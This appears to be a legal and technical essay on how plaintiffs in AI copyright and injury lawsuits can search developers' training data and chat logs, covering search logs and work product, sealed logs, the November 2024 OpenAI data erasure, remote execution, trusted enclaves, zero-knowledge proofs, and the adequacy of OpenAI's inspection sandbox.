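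That omission leaves the reviewers exposed, because ordinary operating systems keep some of these records by default. A storage server that holds the corpus can also log every file the reviewers' machine requests.

How much a file log reveals about the reviewers' thinking depends on how they search. A program that reads the whole corpus opens every file, so the log doesn't show which ones mattered. Using an index is faster, but if an expert uses one and then opens 40 files, the log lists only the 40 that interested her.

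A developer can learn a good deal about its opponent's work from running the system. In the November 2024 letter from The New York Times, Daily News and OpenAI, OpenAI told the court that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with "malformed searches" and complained that they had asked for irrelevant software, including programs for geospatial and audio data. OpenAI was using what it had learned as host to criticise its opponent in court, but the letter doesn't prove that it read the search terms. Engineers can detect an overload without reading them, and OpenAI said it had traced the disruptions partly from what the consultants told it.

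### Search logs and the lawyers' work product

A detailed log discourages reviewers from copying data and lets another expert repeat their searches, but it also lets the developer see what its opponent is looking for. US courts protect this kind of information as work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. An opponent can sometimes obtain factual work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's impressions or theories, is "virtually undiscoverable", according to the Concord order.

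The leading ruling on AI prompts came from Tremblay, a suit by authors against OpenAI. Their complaint included prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise their books, along with its replies. OpenAI demanded the rest of their tests, including those that didn't support their claims, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand them over, reasoning that account settings and negative results were closer to "bare facts" than to opinions.

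In August 2024, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that order. She held that the lawyers had written the prompts and that these contained the lawyers' opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT, as eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) recounts. According to McGuireWoods, she found that the authors had given up protection for the prompts that supported their complaint, but not for the others.

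Judge van Keulen followed Tremblay when she protected the music publishers' failed prompts in Concord. Anthropic had also asked for the account, temperature setting, date and time of each prompt, which is close to what a search log would contain. The judge wrote that the request went too far whether the material was fact or opinion work product, so her refusal didn't depend on Tremblay's classification of prompts as opinion work product.

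Searching a corpus is like prompting a chatbot, because in both a lawyer or expert chooses words in the hope of finding evidence. A judge who followed Tremblay would probably not make reviewers hand over a list of their failed searches. The argument for protecting searches is strongest when the terms reveal a theory of the case. In a suicide case, searches for passages that describe death as a relief would show the developer what the family planned to argue. A script that looks for 10,000 titles already listed in the complaint reveals much less.

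However, both rulings were about records that the plaintiffs held. In a review room, the developer's own machine may create the log, and neither judge decided whether a developer may keep or read one. The Tremblay lawyers' prompts had already passed through OpenAI's servers. In a motion citing testimony from an OpenAI witness, the News Plaintiffs say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples in the paper's complaint. This is one side's account, but if it is right, a developer with records of its opponent's tests may well look at them.

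Reviewers also risk losing work-product protection altogether. Showing work product to an opponent usually waives the protection, and a developer could argue that typing a search into its computer does so. The Bartz terms rule out waiver only for notes saved temporarily on the note-taking computer, and their rule against reading those notes names Anthropic's lawyers but not its engineers. The Microsoft order also preserves the protection for electronic notes, but it has no rule against reading them and bars reviewers from encrypting them.

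Reviewers can easily prevent waiver if they think of it in time. Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge order that a disclosure connected with a case doesn't waive protection there or in any other federal or state proceeding. An agreement between the two sides binds only them unless a judge makes it part of an order. This could matter in Bartz, where the filed copy of the terms is unsigned. A protocol should explicitly cover search terms, commands and lists of opened files, and forbid the developer to read them, because preserving the legal protection doesn't stop anyone from looking.

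A search has less protection once an expert relies on it. An expert who prepares a report for trial generally must disclose the facts and data she considered, so one who testifies that a book appears 40 times should expect to hand over the search that found it. The two sides could agree that the reviewers will disclose the commands behind each reported result and keep the rest sealed. Federal trial judges in California decided Tremblay and Concord, so a judge elsewhere could rule differently.

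### Keeping a log that the developer can't read

A protocol can require a full log without letting the developer read it. The developer mainly needs to know that someone could identify a thief after a leak, and the reviewers need to know that nobody will read the log without a good reason.

Both sides first need to trust the log, especially if it sits on the developer's machine. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. A program can make changes detectable by storing in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters the tenth entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the eleventh.

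An administrator could rewrite an entry in a hash-chained log and recompute every hash after it. To guard against this, each side can copy down the latest hash at the end of the day. Anyone who later rewrites that day's entries will produce a different hash. The log won't show anything the machine never recorded, such as an engineer copying its disk from the underlying server.

Encryption can then keep the log closed. The review machine encrypts each entry with a public key, which can't decrypt it, and a neutral custodian, such as a retired judge or a computer forensics firm, holds the private key that can. If the two sides don't want to trust the custodian alone, a program can split the private key among the developer, the reviewers and the custodian so that any two of them can open the log. The developer then can't read the log alone, and the reviewers can't block an investigation that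 the developer and the custodian both support.

The protocol should define what counts as suspicion. It might let the custodian open the log if text from the corpus appears online, or if the machine sends out more data than the approved exports contain. The custodian would read only the entries from the hours in question and report whether someone had copied data, without disclosing the search terms. In the meantime, the developer could see login times and the volume of data leaving the machine.

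A sealed log should deter a reviewer about as well as an open one, since she knows the custodian can read it. It costs more because someone has to pay the custodian. It protects only the stored record, not the memory of a virtual machine while a search is running.

Software can also check exports before a person sees them. It can reject encrypted files, flag names and phone numbers, and measure how much of an outgoing file matches the corpus. In a copyright suit, the matching text is the evidence, so the software should limit matching text rather than block it. It might approve any excerpt under 200 words and send longer ones to a person, with a daily limit on the total.

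A thief could hide data in an export that looks harmless. A million match scores between 0 and 1, each with eight decimal places, could carry about 3.3 megabytes of hidden data, enough for six novels. Rounding the scores to two decimal places would cut that to about 0.8 megabytes. Neither amount would expose much of a 60-terabyte corpus, but 3.3 megabytes could hold more than 1,000 short private conversations from chat logs. The same risk probably explains why the Microsoft order bans encoded notes.

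### How research facilities check results

Statistical agencies and health services have a similar problem when they let researchers analyse people's records in a secure facility. The researchers can study individual records inside, but trained staff check their tables and graphs before releasing them. A common rule is to withhold any figure based on fewer than a set number of people, often ten.

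The staff also compare new results with earlier ones. Suppose one table shows that 57 patients at a clinic took a drug, and a second table, which leaves out the clinic's only patient over 90, shows 56. Each number looks safe on its own, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the patient over 90 took the drug. SACRO, software developed by researchers in Britain, applies such rules automatically and leaves the final decision to a human checker.

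These rules would work well for statistics from chat logs. An expert in an injury suit could take out of the room a count of the conversations in which each version of a chatbot discouraged a user from seeking help, as long as no count was small enough to identify someone. The rules are poorly suited to copied text, because a minimum count of ten would prevent an expert from reporting that a corpus contains one copy of a novel. Also, a research facility's checkers have no stake in what a study finds, whereas under the Bartz and Microsoft terms the defendant's side reviews the evidence against it.

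One person spending five minutes on each matching passage would need about two weeks to check 1,000 passages and about 40 years to check a million. People can therefore check only samples and the exports that software flags.

A researcher will complain if a checker blocks a safe table, but nobody may ever learn that it released something dangerous. A count of known leaks would therefore make a facility's checking look more accurate than it is. The two sides in a lawsuit could measure how often the checker misses personal details by planting made-up ones in 100 trial exports and counting how many it catches. They should also test for excessive caution, since OpenAI described the heavy redactions in its chat sample as "intentionally robust", according to the News Plaintiffs.

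### The erasure of November 2024

After OpenAI's engineers erased the news publishers' programs and search results from a virtual machine on 14 November 2024, the company recovered much of the data but not the file names or the folder structure, according to the publishers' letter to the court, which MediaPost quotes. Without those, the publishers said, they could not use the files to determine where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. They had learned only the day before writing that the recovered data was unusable. By their account, their experts and lawyers had to redo a week's work. (Yadav (2024), in *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, puts it at "weeks", but Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, also reports a week.)

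According to Yadav, OpenAI blamed a "system misconfiguration" that resulted from a change the publishers had requested. It said the change had removed folder structures and file names from a temporary cache drive, and denied that any files were permanently lost. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (2024) describes the two sides' subsequent argument over whether OpenAI had deleted the evidence or only reformatted it.

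Both accounts could be largely true. A computer usually stores a file's contents separately from its name and folder location. If the name and location are destroyed, recovery software may still find the contents but give each file an arbitrary name. Suppose an expert had saved a list of matching articles as "results.csv" in a folder named after a GPT-4 dataset. The recovered file would still list the articles, but nothing in it would connect them to GPT-4.

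The expert could guard against this by writing the dataset, model, date and search command at the top of every results file. The Bartz terms require similar details at the top of each passage in a print request, but not in the reviewers' working files.

The dispute over who caused the erasure also shows that a log should cover the developer's staff as well as the reviewers. A record of who requested the change, which command the engineer ran and what the system did next could have settled much of the dispute. It would not have revealed what the publishers were searching for, so the developer would have had little reason to seal it.

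The loss delayed the publishers' work and gave them another reason to ask that OpenAI do the searching. They told the court that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own datasets, then spent another three months negotiating which searches it would run, according to their July 2026 motion for sanctions. The motion also seeks payment for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the review environment. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, said the motion asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence". However, the motion's main complaint about destruction concerns chat logs rather than this erasure.

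Snapshots would probably have saved most of the work. A snapshot preserves a disk at a particular moment, including its folders and file names, and a virtual machine's host can take one automatically every night. If an engineer wipes the disk the next afternoon, the reviewers lose less than a day's work. But the engineer may also be able to delete the snapshots, and a fault in the storage system could destroy them along with the original, so the reviewers also need a backup on separate storage.

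Reviewers can't take a backup of their results out of the environment, because the results contain passages from the training corpus and the export rules forbid removing them. The encrypted backup can stay inside, in storage that prevents anyone, including administrators, from deleting it before a set date. The reviewers can hold the only key. If the results take up 100 gigabytes, storing 30 nightly copies would cost about $60 a month at two cents per gigabyte. The reviewers can keep their programs outside the environment if the programs contain no training text.

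The reviewers should restore a backup on the first day to check that it works. The developer should take a new snapshot before changing anything on the reviewers' machine, even if the reviewers asked for the change. The Bartz terms have no clause on snapshots or backups, and neither does the order for Microsoft's data, which Judge Wang signed four months after the erasure.

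## Analysis without showing reviewers the data

A developer that already checks everything leaving the review environment could also keep reviewers from seeing the data and send them only the answers to their questions. Engineers have built systems like this for outside audits of AI companies. These systems rely on staff who approve each program, on special hardware, or on mathematical proofs.

### Remote execution

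In remote execution, the developer runs the expert's program on the real data. The expert writes and tests the program using mock data, which has the same fields and formats as the real files but invented contents, and then submits it. The developer reads the program and either asks for changes or approves it. Once it is approved, the developer runs it and checks the result before releasing it.

OpenMined and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on a training dataset using PySyft, OpenMined's free software. In the example code that OpenMined posted in October 2024, outsiders can reach one server, which holds only mock data. A second server inside the company's network holds the real data, and an employee reviews each request and passes back the results.

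EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, according to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. Most were public web text, but some came from a non-public set, supplied by the UK's AI Safety Institute, that was rich in material on certain biological agents. The outside evaluator asked whether the dataset contained information about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), three fairly harmless agents that stood in for dangerous ones.

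The program ranked documents by TF-IDF, a score that rises when a document uses a search term often and few other documents use that term. The organisers knew which documents were relevant, so they could measure precision (the share of returned documents that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the search returned).

| Search term | Documents returned | Precision | Recall | Relevant documents missed (estimate) |
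|---|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01%, or about 20 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 4 |
| "RSV" | 0.03%, or about 60 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 4 |
| "influenza" | 0.03%, or about 60 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 10 |

EleutherAI inspected roughly 60 flagged documents and released only a summary to the evaluator. (The percentages imply more, about 140 if no document matched two terms.)

The demonstration answered its yes-or-no question, but a count made without seeing the documents can be badly wrong. An expert who reported 60 documents about RSV would have overstated the true number, about 11, more than fivefold. RSV also stands for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which may explain some of the false hits. In a lawsuit, nobody would have a list of the right answers, and the expert couldn't open the documents to find out what had gone wrong. OpenMined suggests that a developer might release small samples for this purpose.

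OpenMined left for future work the problem of verifying that the program ran as written and on the promised data. That gap is tolerable between partners but much more serious when the defendant runs the program.

Companies have also used remote execution on real business records. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 project at Dailymotion, a French video site. Researchers explained exactly how they would test whether the site's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and Dailymotion approved their code. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote such videos. The company avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data.

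In all, four outside researchers queried Dailymotion and LinkedIn this way, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website. The software used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an answer looks much the same whether or not it includes any one person's data. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, which the companies set. In a lawsuit, a judge would have to set it, because otherwise the defendant would decide how many questions its opponent could ask. If the noise typically changes a count by about ten, a count of 5,000 chats is still useful, but a count can't show whether a single novel was copied.

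### Trusted hardware

A developer that runs the expert's program on its own server can read her search terms. It could also run a different program and send back a false answer. Chipmakers have designed trusted hardware to prevent both.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor sets up a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The encryption key is temporary and no software can read it, so the company that owns the server sees only scrambled data.

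Attestation is a signed statement of which code the enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs these hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number, which must appear in the signed statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. Both sides then compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to, ideally after building that software themselves from public source code. They send in their data only after these checks pass, and they encrypt it so that only that enclave can read it.

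In a copyright suit, the two sides could agree on a short public program that counts the documents containing a phrase. The developer would submit the corpus, and the reviewers would submit their phrases and receive the counts. The developer could approve the program once without learning the phrases. Attestation doesn't prove that the corpus is complete, so the developer would still have to supply a manifest and a sworn declaration.

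Nvidia extended this protection to AI accelerators with its H100 chip. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK institute supplied test questions. The small model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public, stood in for secret material. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and computing the result took 71 seconds, and writing, reviewing and approving the code took the rest.

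Google ran the first double-blind test of a proprietary commercial model on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, supplied secret prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

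The MLCommons prompts covered self-harm among other hazards, so an expert in a suicide case could plausibly use the same design. She could run a dead user's conversations through an old version of a chatbot without showing the developer which messages she tested.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the pilot. AVERI accepted that the evaluators could not inspect proprietary parts of Google's program for running the model. Outsiders could not rebuild every layer of the software to confirm its hash. Google's own service checked and signed the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. The model ran on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator, and protecting a cluster large enough for a trillion-parameter model is still future work.

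The protection slows computation only slightly if engineers configure it well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that it cut throughput on Nvidia's newer B200 chips by about 1% to 3%, but by 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential-computing company. A week-long test that costs $16,000 without protection would cost about $500 more at a 3% loss and almost $11,000 more at a 40% loss. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of speed on the older H100, and the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

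In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks that weakened these guarantees. One of them, TEE.fail, let someone with access to the server extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems using cheap equipment. It also broke attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, as SecurityWeek reported. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD said their products aren't meant to withstand attackers with physical access, and neither plans a fix.

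That answer should not reassure reviewers much if the enclave sits in the developer's own data centre. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to cheat, but the 2025 attacks suggest that a company with physical access to the server might be able to cheat without the manufacturer's help. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. The parties to a lawsuit would do better to rent the enclave from a company with no stake in the case. The developer would then have to accept a small risk that the host's staff could attack the machine and steal the model's weights.

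### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, and checking it doesn't require trusting a chip or a host. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that, like a hash, ties the developer to that exact data. It then produces a proof that anyone can check against the commitment. The statement might be that exactly 412 of the committed documents contain a certain passage, or that the committed weights produced a certain reply to a certain prompt.

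The developer's software writes the whole computation as a long list of equations. Roughly, the checker multiplies each equation by a random number and tests the sum. If even one equation is false, the sum will almost certainly be wrong. This makes a proof much stronger than a spot check of a few steps. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of error for one such system at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

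Proofs about models have improved quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a customer check that a reply came from the model the provider committed to.

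| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | About 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Yes |

Each Sable proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. A developer therefore couldn't use Sable for a long series of tests on a secret model. FlashProve, a prototype, avoids this problem. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally.

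The bigger difficulty for litigation is that both systems prove things about a substitute for the original model. Commercial models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results vary slightly between machines, so Sable and FlashProve replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. According to Solberg, FlashProve's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's differed at about 14%. A developer could therefore prove that the substitute refuses a dangerous request even though the model the public used would have begun to answer it. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choice of tokens, so it couldn't verify a test that generates 1,000 different replies to the same message.

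In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove statements about the model in actual use by checking random samples of its normal calculations. But a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. With the default settings, a provider could also skip almost half of the computation and still pass the check.

Proofs about training are less mature. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of separate operations, but it doesn't report proving a complete training run.

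Solberg's figures allow a rough estimate for a training corpus. Proving one step of BLAKE3, a hash function that reads 64 bytes at a time, takes 2.8 microseconds. A 60-terabyte corpus contains almost a trillion such blocks, so proving that the files match their hashes would take about a month on one graphics processor. This estimate excludes the search itself and one part of the proof that Solberg hasn't measured. A hundred processors could do the hashing in under eight hours, so the approach might be feasible, but an enclave could count occurrences of the same passage at nearly the speed of an ordinary search.

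### A count and a folder

Suppose a reviewer makes two requests: "count the documents containing this passage" and "show me what else is in this folder".

The count suits all three methods because the program is short, both sides can understand it, and a single number reveals almost nothing else about the corpus. Remote execution takes the fewest resources if the reviewers trust the developer to run the program honestly. An enclave removes much of the need for that trust and hides the passage. A zero-knowledge proof would give the strongest assurance but take far more resources.

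Even a simple count can fail without a blind reviewer noticing. If the corpus uses a different style of quotation mark from the one the program searches for, the program may return zero, and the reviewer can't open a file to see why. The developer's mock data therefore has to copy the real data's flaws as well as its format, or programs written using it will miss things.

None of the methods works well for the request for the folder, because the answer is the data itself. The reviewer could ask for substitutes, such as the number of files, the websites they came from or the most common words, but she has to think of each question in advance. If a folder of posts encouraging suicide also contains an engineer's note explaining why the company kept them, she won't find the note through counts unless she already suspects it exists.

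Exploration also takes many small steps, each of which depends on the last. An expert in a review room might open 30 files in an hour. If a developer took five business days to approve each look, as Anthropic may for print requests, 30 looks would take about seven months. At 28 minutes each, the time the 2024 enclave trial needed, they would still take 14 hours. Reviewers would do better to explore some folders in person first, then use what they learned to write programs that count things across the whole corpus.

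### Who approves the program

In every deployment Beers and Toner describe, the owner of the model or data could refuse any question. They suggest legislation to override refusals of important research. A plaintiff can already ask a judge to override a refusal, but doing so for each rejected program could take more time than the search was worth.

The developer needs someone to read the code, because a program described as a count could copy whole documents. But code can reveal more about a lawyer's strategy than a search log does. A log might show only that the expert searched for "relief", while a program that compares how often that word appears near "death" in two versions of a safety dataset reveals the theory of the case. Researchers who explain their purpose, as those at Dailymotion did, reveal even more.

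A neutral computer scientist could read the code instead and tell the developer only whether it was safe to run. The court would have to appoint someone who understands both the software and the rules on work product, and the parties would have to pay.

PySyft offers a partial technical solution. One side can black out portions of its code, and the software checks that the hidden portions use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Trask and colleagues reason that trade secrets lie in how a programmer combines elementary operations, so the list itself reveals little. But this method couldn't be applied to all of Google's code in the Gemini pilot, and Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

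### Defending an answer from unseen data

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. If an expert has not read any of the documents in a corpus, opposing counsel will likely raise this on cross-examination.

A count of word-for-word matches is the easiest result to defend. The other side can run the same program on the same files, and a match needs no interpretation. A count of documents that "encourage self-harm" is much harder to defend, because it depends on judgments that the expert couldn't check against the text.

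She could measure the program's errors without seeing the data. A neutral person could plant 100 altered copies of a passage in the corpus before the search. If the program found 95 of them, she could testify that it catches about 95% of copies altered that way, give or take four percentage points. The neutral person could also read 100 of the real matches and report how many were correct. OpenMined likewise advises evaluators to measure a program's performance before running it remotely.

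The developer would still have an advantage, because its staff can read every match and explain why it is harmless, while the plaintiff's expert can't read the documents the program missed. If the program finds no matches, the developer will present that as proof that the material is absent, and the expert can respond only with the program's error rate. A judge might hold this imbalance against a developer that insisted on hiding the data, but a plaintiff would be unwise to depend on the judge doing so.

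A recognised standard would make such evidence easier to admit. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use protected data and models, and plans to use the results to inform voluntary standards. The published uses of these systems so far are audits, research projects and safety tests. Beers and Toner do not report that a court has used one, and neither do Trask and colleagues.

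The closest parallel in the copyright suits is OpenAI's 2025 plan for comparing deleted and surviving chats. The publishers would have received only hit counts, with no trusted hardware or proof to verify the counts.

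## Whether restricted environments are adequate at this scale

A review environment is adequate if reviewers can use it to answer the disputed question before the court's deadline, with proof that holds up in court. It doesn't have to be the quickest way to the answer, and it may be adequate for one question but not another. A newspaper that wants to know whether a developer trained on its journalism needs only some solid examples. But the publishers suing OpenAI want damages for each article, as Rijo reports, so they need a list of articles, with a file, a dataset and a model for each.

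Developers can make a good argument for restricting reviewers. It has four premises:

1. A leak would do serious harm that nobody could undo.
2. Isolating the material lowers that risk more than legal duties of confidentiality would.
3. Reviewers can still find what matters in the time they have.
4. The developer has no much better means of searching that it keeps to itself.

### How much harm a leak would do

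The argument is strongest for chat logs. If 20 million conversations appeared online, no court could make them private again, and the people harmed would have no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI (2025) argued in December that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with Rule 26's proportionality requirement. Maisel, a lawyer for the publishers, had already called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

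Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Judge Wang took users' privacy seriously but found that OpenAI had not shown how the chats put anyone at risk, given the existing safeguards. The News Plaintiffs recount that Judge Stein, when he upheld her order, considered the privacy interest weaker than in a wiretapping case because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

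Some risk remains, since a person who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an employer may be recognisable without a name. But the judges rejected only OpenAI's argument for withholding the logs, and access to them remained restricted. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company provided the logs under access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

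A leaked training corpus would mainly do commercial harm, which fades as models age. The publishers asked about eight families of models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI published the proportions of GPT-3's training data in 2020, and a rival would learn less from GPT-4's training data each year. Other writers also have an interest in keeping the corpus secret, because a leak would recirculate their books and articles. Model weights remain the most valuable thing to steal.

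### What isolation adds to a promise

A protective order strongly deters lawyers and experts, whose careers depend on judges trusting them. It can't stop a hacker who breaks into a law firm or prevent an accident. Isolation helps with both, but how much depends on how quickly someone could copy the material. The times below assume a connection of one gigabit per second, a common office speed, and five kilobytes per chat.

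| Material | Approximate size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| List of data sources and their proportions | 1 megabyte | Under a second |
| 20 million chats | 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours |
| Text corpus | 300 terabytes | 28 days |

Copying the whole corpus would saturate an office internet connection for four weeks, so monitoring the connection protects the corpus almost as well as an air gap would. Isolation is most useful for the chat logs and model weights. The logs could be copied before anyone looked at an alert.

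Isolation is least useful for protecting the list of sources, which is probably the most valuable secret in the corpus. An expert could remember the main entries, and only her legal duties would stop her from telling a rival. Isolation does prevent theft of the text itself, but most of that text is available elsewhere. The second premise is therefore weaker for a training corpus than developers suggest.

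Under the Midjourney order of September 2026, Midjourney agreed to copy its training data into storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. This change of control does not necessarily undermine this premise further, because the studios can isolate the data behind the same firewalls that Midjourney could use. Midjourney did give up the ability to decide who works on the data and when.

The data also differed, since it consisted of images and video and included no private conversations. Size explains less, because other image companies have transferred 60 to 100 terabytes, perhaps a fifth to a third of the size of OpenAI's text. The order is good evidence against the narrower claim that only the developer can keep a training corpus safe, though the copy is too new to have much of a security record.

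### The OpenAI sandbox

The newspapers' inspection of OpenAI's training data is the best test of whether reviewers can find what they need. The Times asked for documents on the use of its articles in February 2024. At a hearing on 12 September, OpenAI told Judge Wang that it did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". It said a search would take both the publishers and OpenAI a very long time.

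OpenAI proposed providing laptops for the inspection in a single room in San Francisco, where neither of the law firms representing the Times and the Daily News had an office. According to the News Plaintiffs' sanctions motion, which quotes the transcript, the judge questioned why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to do the searching. She then ordered the creation of what she called a "sandbox" and told the two sides to work out how to equip it.

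OpenAI rejected that word in its November 2024 joint letter with The New York Times and Daily News. It said it had built the virtual machine and installed hundreds of software tools and tens of gigabytes of the plaintiffs' own data. The virtual machines evidently did not replace the room, since the publishers describe repeated cross-country trips and days "locked in the sandbox". The publishers seem to have had the drawbacks of both arrangements, since they had to travel to San Francisco and use machines that OpenAI's engineers controlled.

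The two sides signed the inspection protocol on 4 October 2024, and the publishers asked to begin two business days later. OpenAI said the data had been available since early June and that the signed protocol was effectively the one it had offered months before. If so, the publishers lost about four months negotiating terms that barely changed, though they would presumably answer that a protocol is worth negotiating.

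In the first week, the publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions, which cut off access to the data for many hours and prevented continuous searches. They said OpenAI had refused to install some programs, installed others late or incorrectly, and shut down running searches. OpenAI blamed the consultants' searches and said the disruptions stopped once the consultants followed its advice on "basic resource-management techniques".

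Both accounts are plausible. Object storage can handle a limited number of requests at a time. If a program opens thousands of files at once, requests pile up, some fail, and other users' programs stall. A careful programmer limits how many files the program opens at a time, and a careful host also limits each user's requests and queues the excess, so that one badly written search can't halt the others. OpenAI said it stress-tested the system after the trouble began, though it would have been better to do so before the reviewers arrived.

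According to Dataconomy, the publishers' teams spent more than 150 hours searching between 1 November and shortly after OpenAI's engineers erased the teams' work on one machine that month. For comparison, a program reading 500 megabytes a second gets through 270 terabytes in 150 hours. The teams' hours were people's time, and OpenAI's machines were probably faster, but the comparison suggests that the schedule allowed little repeated searching without an index. OpenAI maintains that after the erasure the Times needed only to run its searches again, but one full search can take days.

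### What the reviewers managed to prove

Even so, by 1 November the publishers had found millions of their works in 27 person-days. If "millions" means at least two million, they found more than 70,000 works per person-day. No one could find that many by reading, so the automated searches must have worked reasonably well once the system was stable. The sandbox was adequate within three weeks for determining whether OpenAI had trained on their journalism.

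The question of which works OpenAI used for which models was still open. With nearly 20 million works and eight model families, there were about 160 million combinations to check. A program could check them all quickly if it had two tables, one matching articles to datasets and the other matching datasets to models. Reviewers can build the first table by searching, but only the developer can supply the second. Better search tools would not let reviewers build it themselves.

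The publishers also complained that they did not know how many works they had yet to find. They could have estimated the number by comparing two kinds of search. Suppose a search by headline finds 2 million articles, a search by web address finds 1.5 million, and 1.2 million appear in both. The headline search found 80% of the articles that the address search found. If it found the same share of all the articles, the corpus contains about 2.5 million, of which the two searches together found 2.3 million. The estimate is probably too low, because both searches would miss an article that another website copied under a new headline. A judge could still use it to see roughly how much work remained.

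The publishers also told the court that they would need far less from the inspection environment if OpenAI admitted to training on all or most of their articles. Such an admission would establish, without any searching, that OpenAI had used their articles in general, but the publishers would still need a list of the works used to claim damages for each one.

The sandbox evidently did not stop the publishers from building a case that now covers 10.8 million works. But it was only one source of their evidence, since OpenAI later ran searches for them and produced some datasets of its own. The number of works alone therefore can't show that the sandbox was adequate.

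### Whether the restrictions caused the trouble

Size alone can make training data hard to review, even outside a restricted review room. The artists suing Stability AI received a copy of about 100 terabytes of data and still could not tell which files belonged to which model. In Bartz, the plaintiffs worked under strict room rules and won a settlement covering an agreed list of books. Much of the identification came from the pirate libraries' catalogues, so the result owed more to well-labelled data than to the room.

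OpenAI also said that the Authors Guild, Raw Story, the Tremblay plaintiffs and the newspapers had all used its environment without problems, except during the first visit by the newspapers' consultants. But the Tremblay plaintiffs had to cancel a search after six hours, and they later persuaded a judge to order the transfer of a whole dataset.

The size of the corpus is OpenAI's strongest argument about practicality. It told the court that there were no precedents for inspecting so much unstructured text. The size explains why OpenAI didn't ship hard drives to the law firms, but it is a weaker excuse for slow searches. A hundred machines, each searching for many phrases at once, could have checked the corpus for three distinctive phrases from each of 20 million articles in a few passes of under two hours each.

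An index would have made follow-up questions much faster, but the compact program that Xu and colleagues tested appeared only in 2025, too late for the newspapers' first inspection. With such an index, at 0.4 seconds a phrase, looking up three short phrases from each of the 10.8 million works now at issue would take 150 days if the searches ran one at a time, or a day and a half if 100 ran at once and the storage were fast enough to serve them all.

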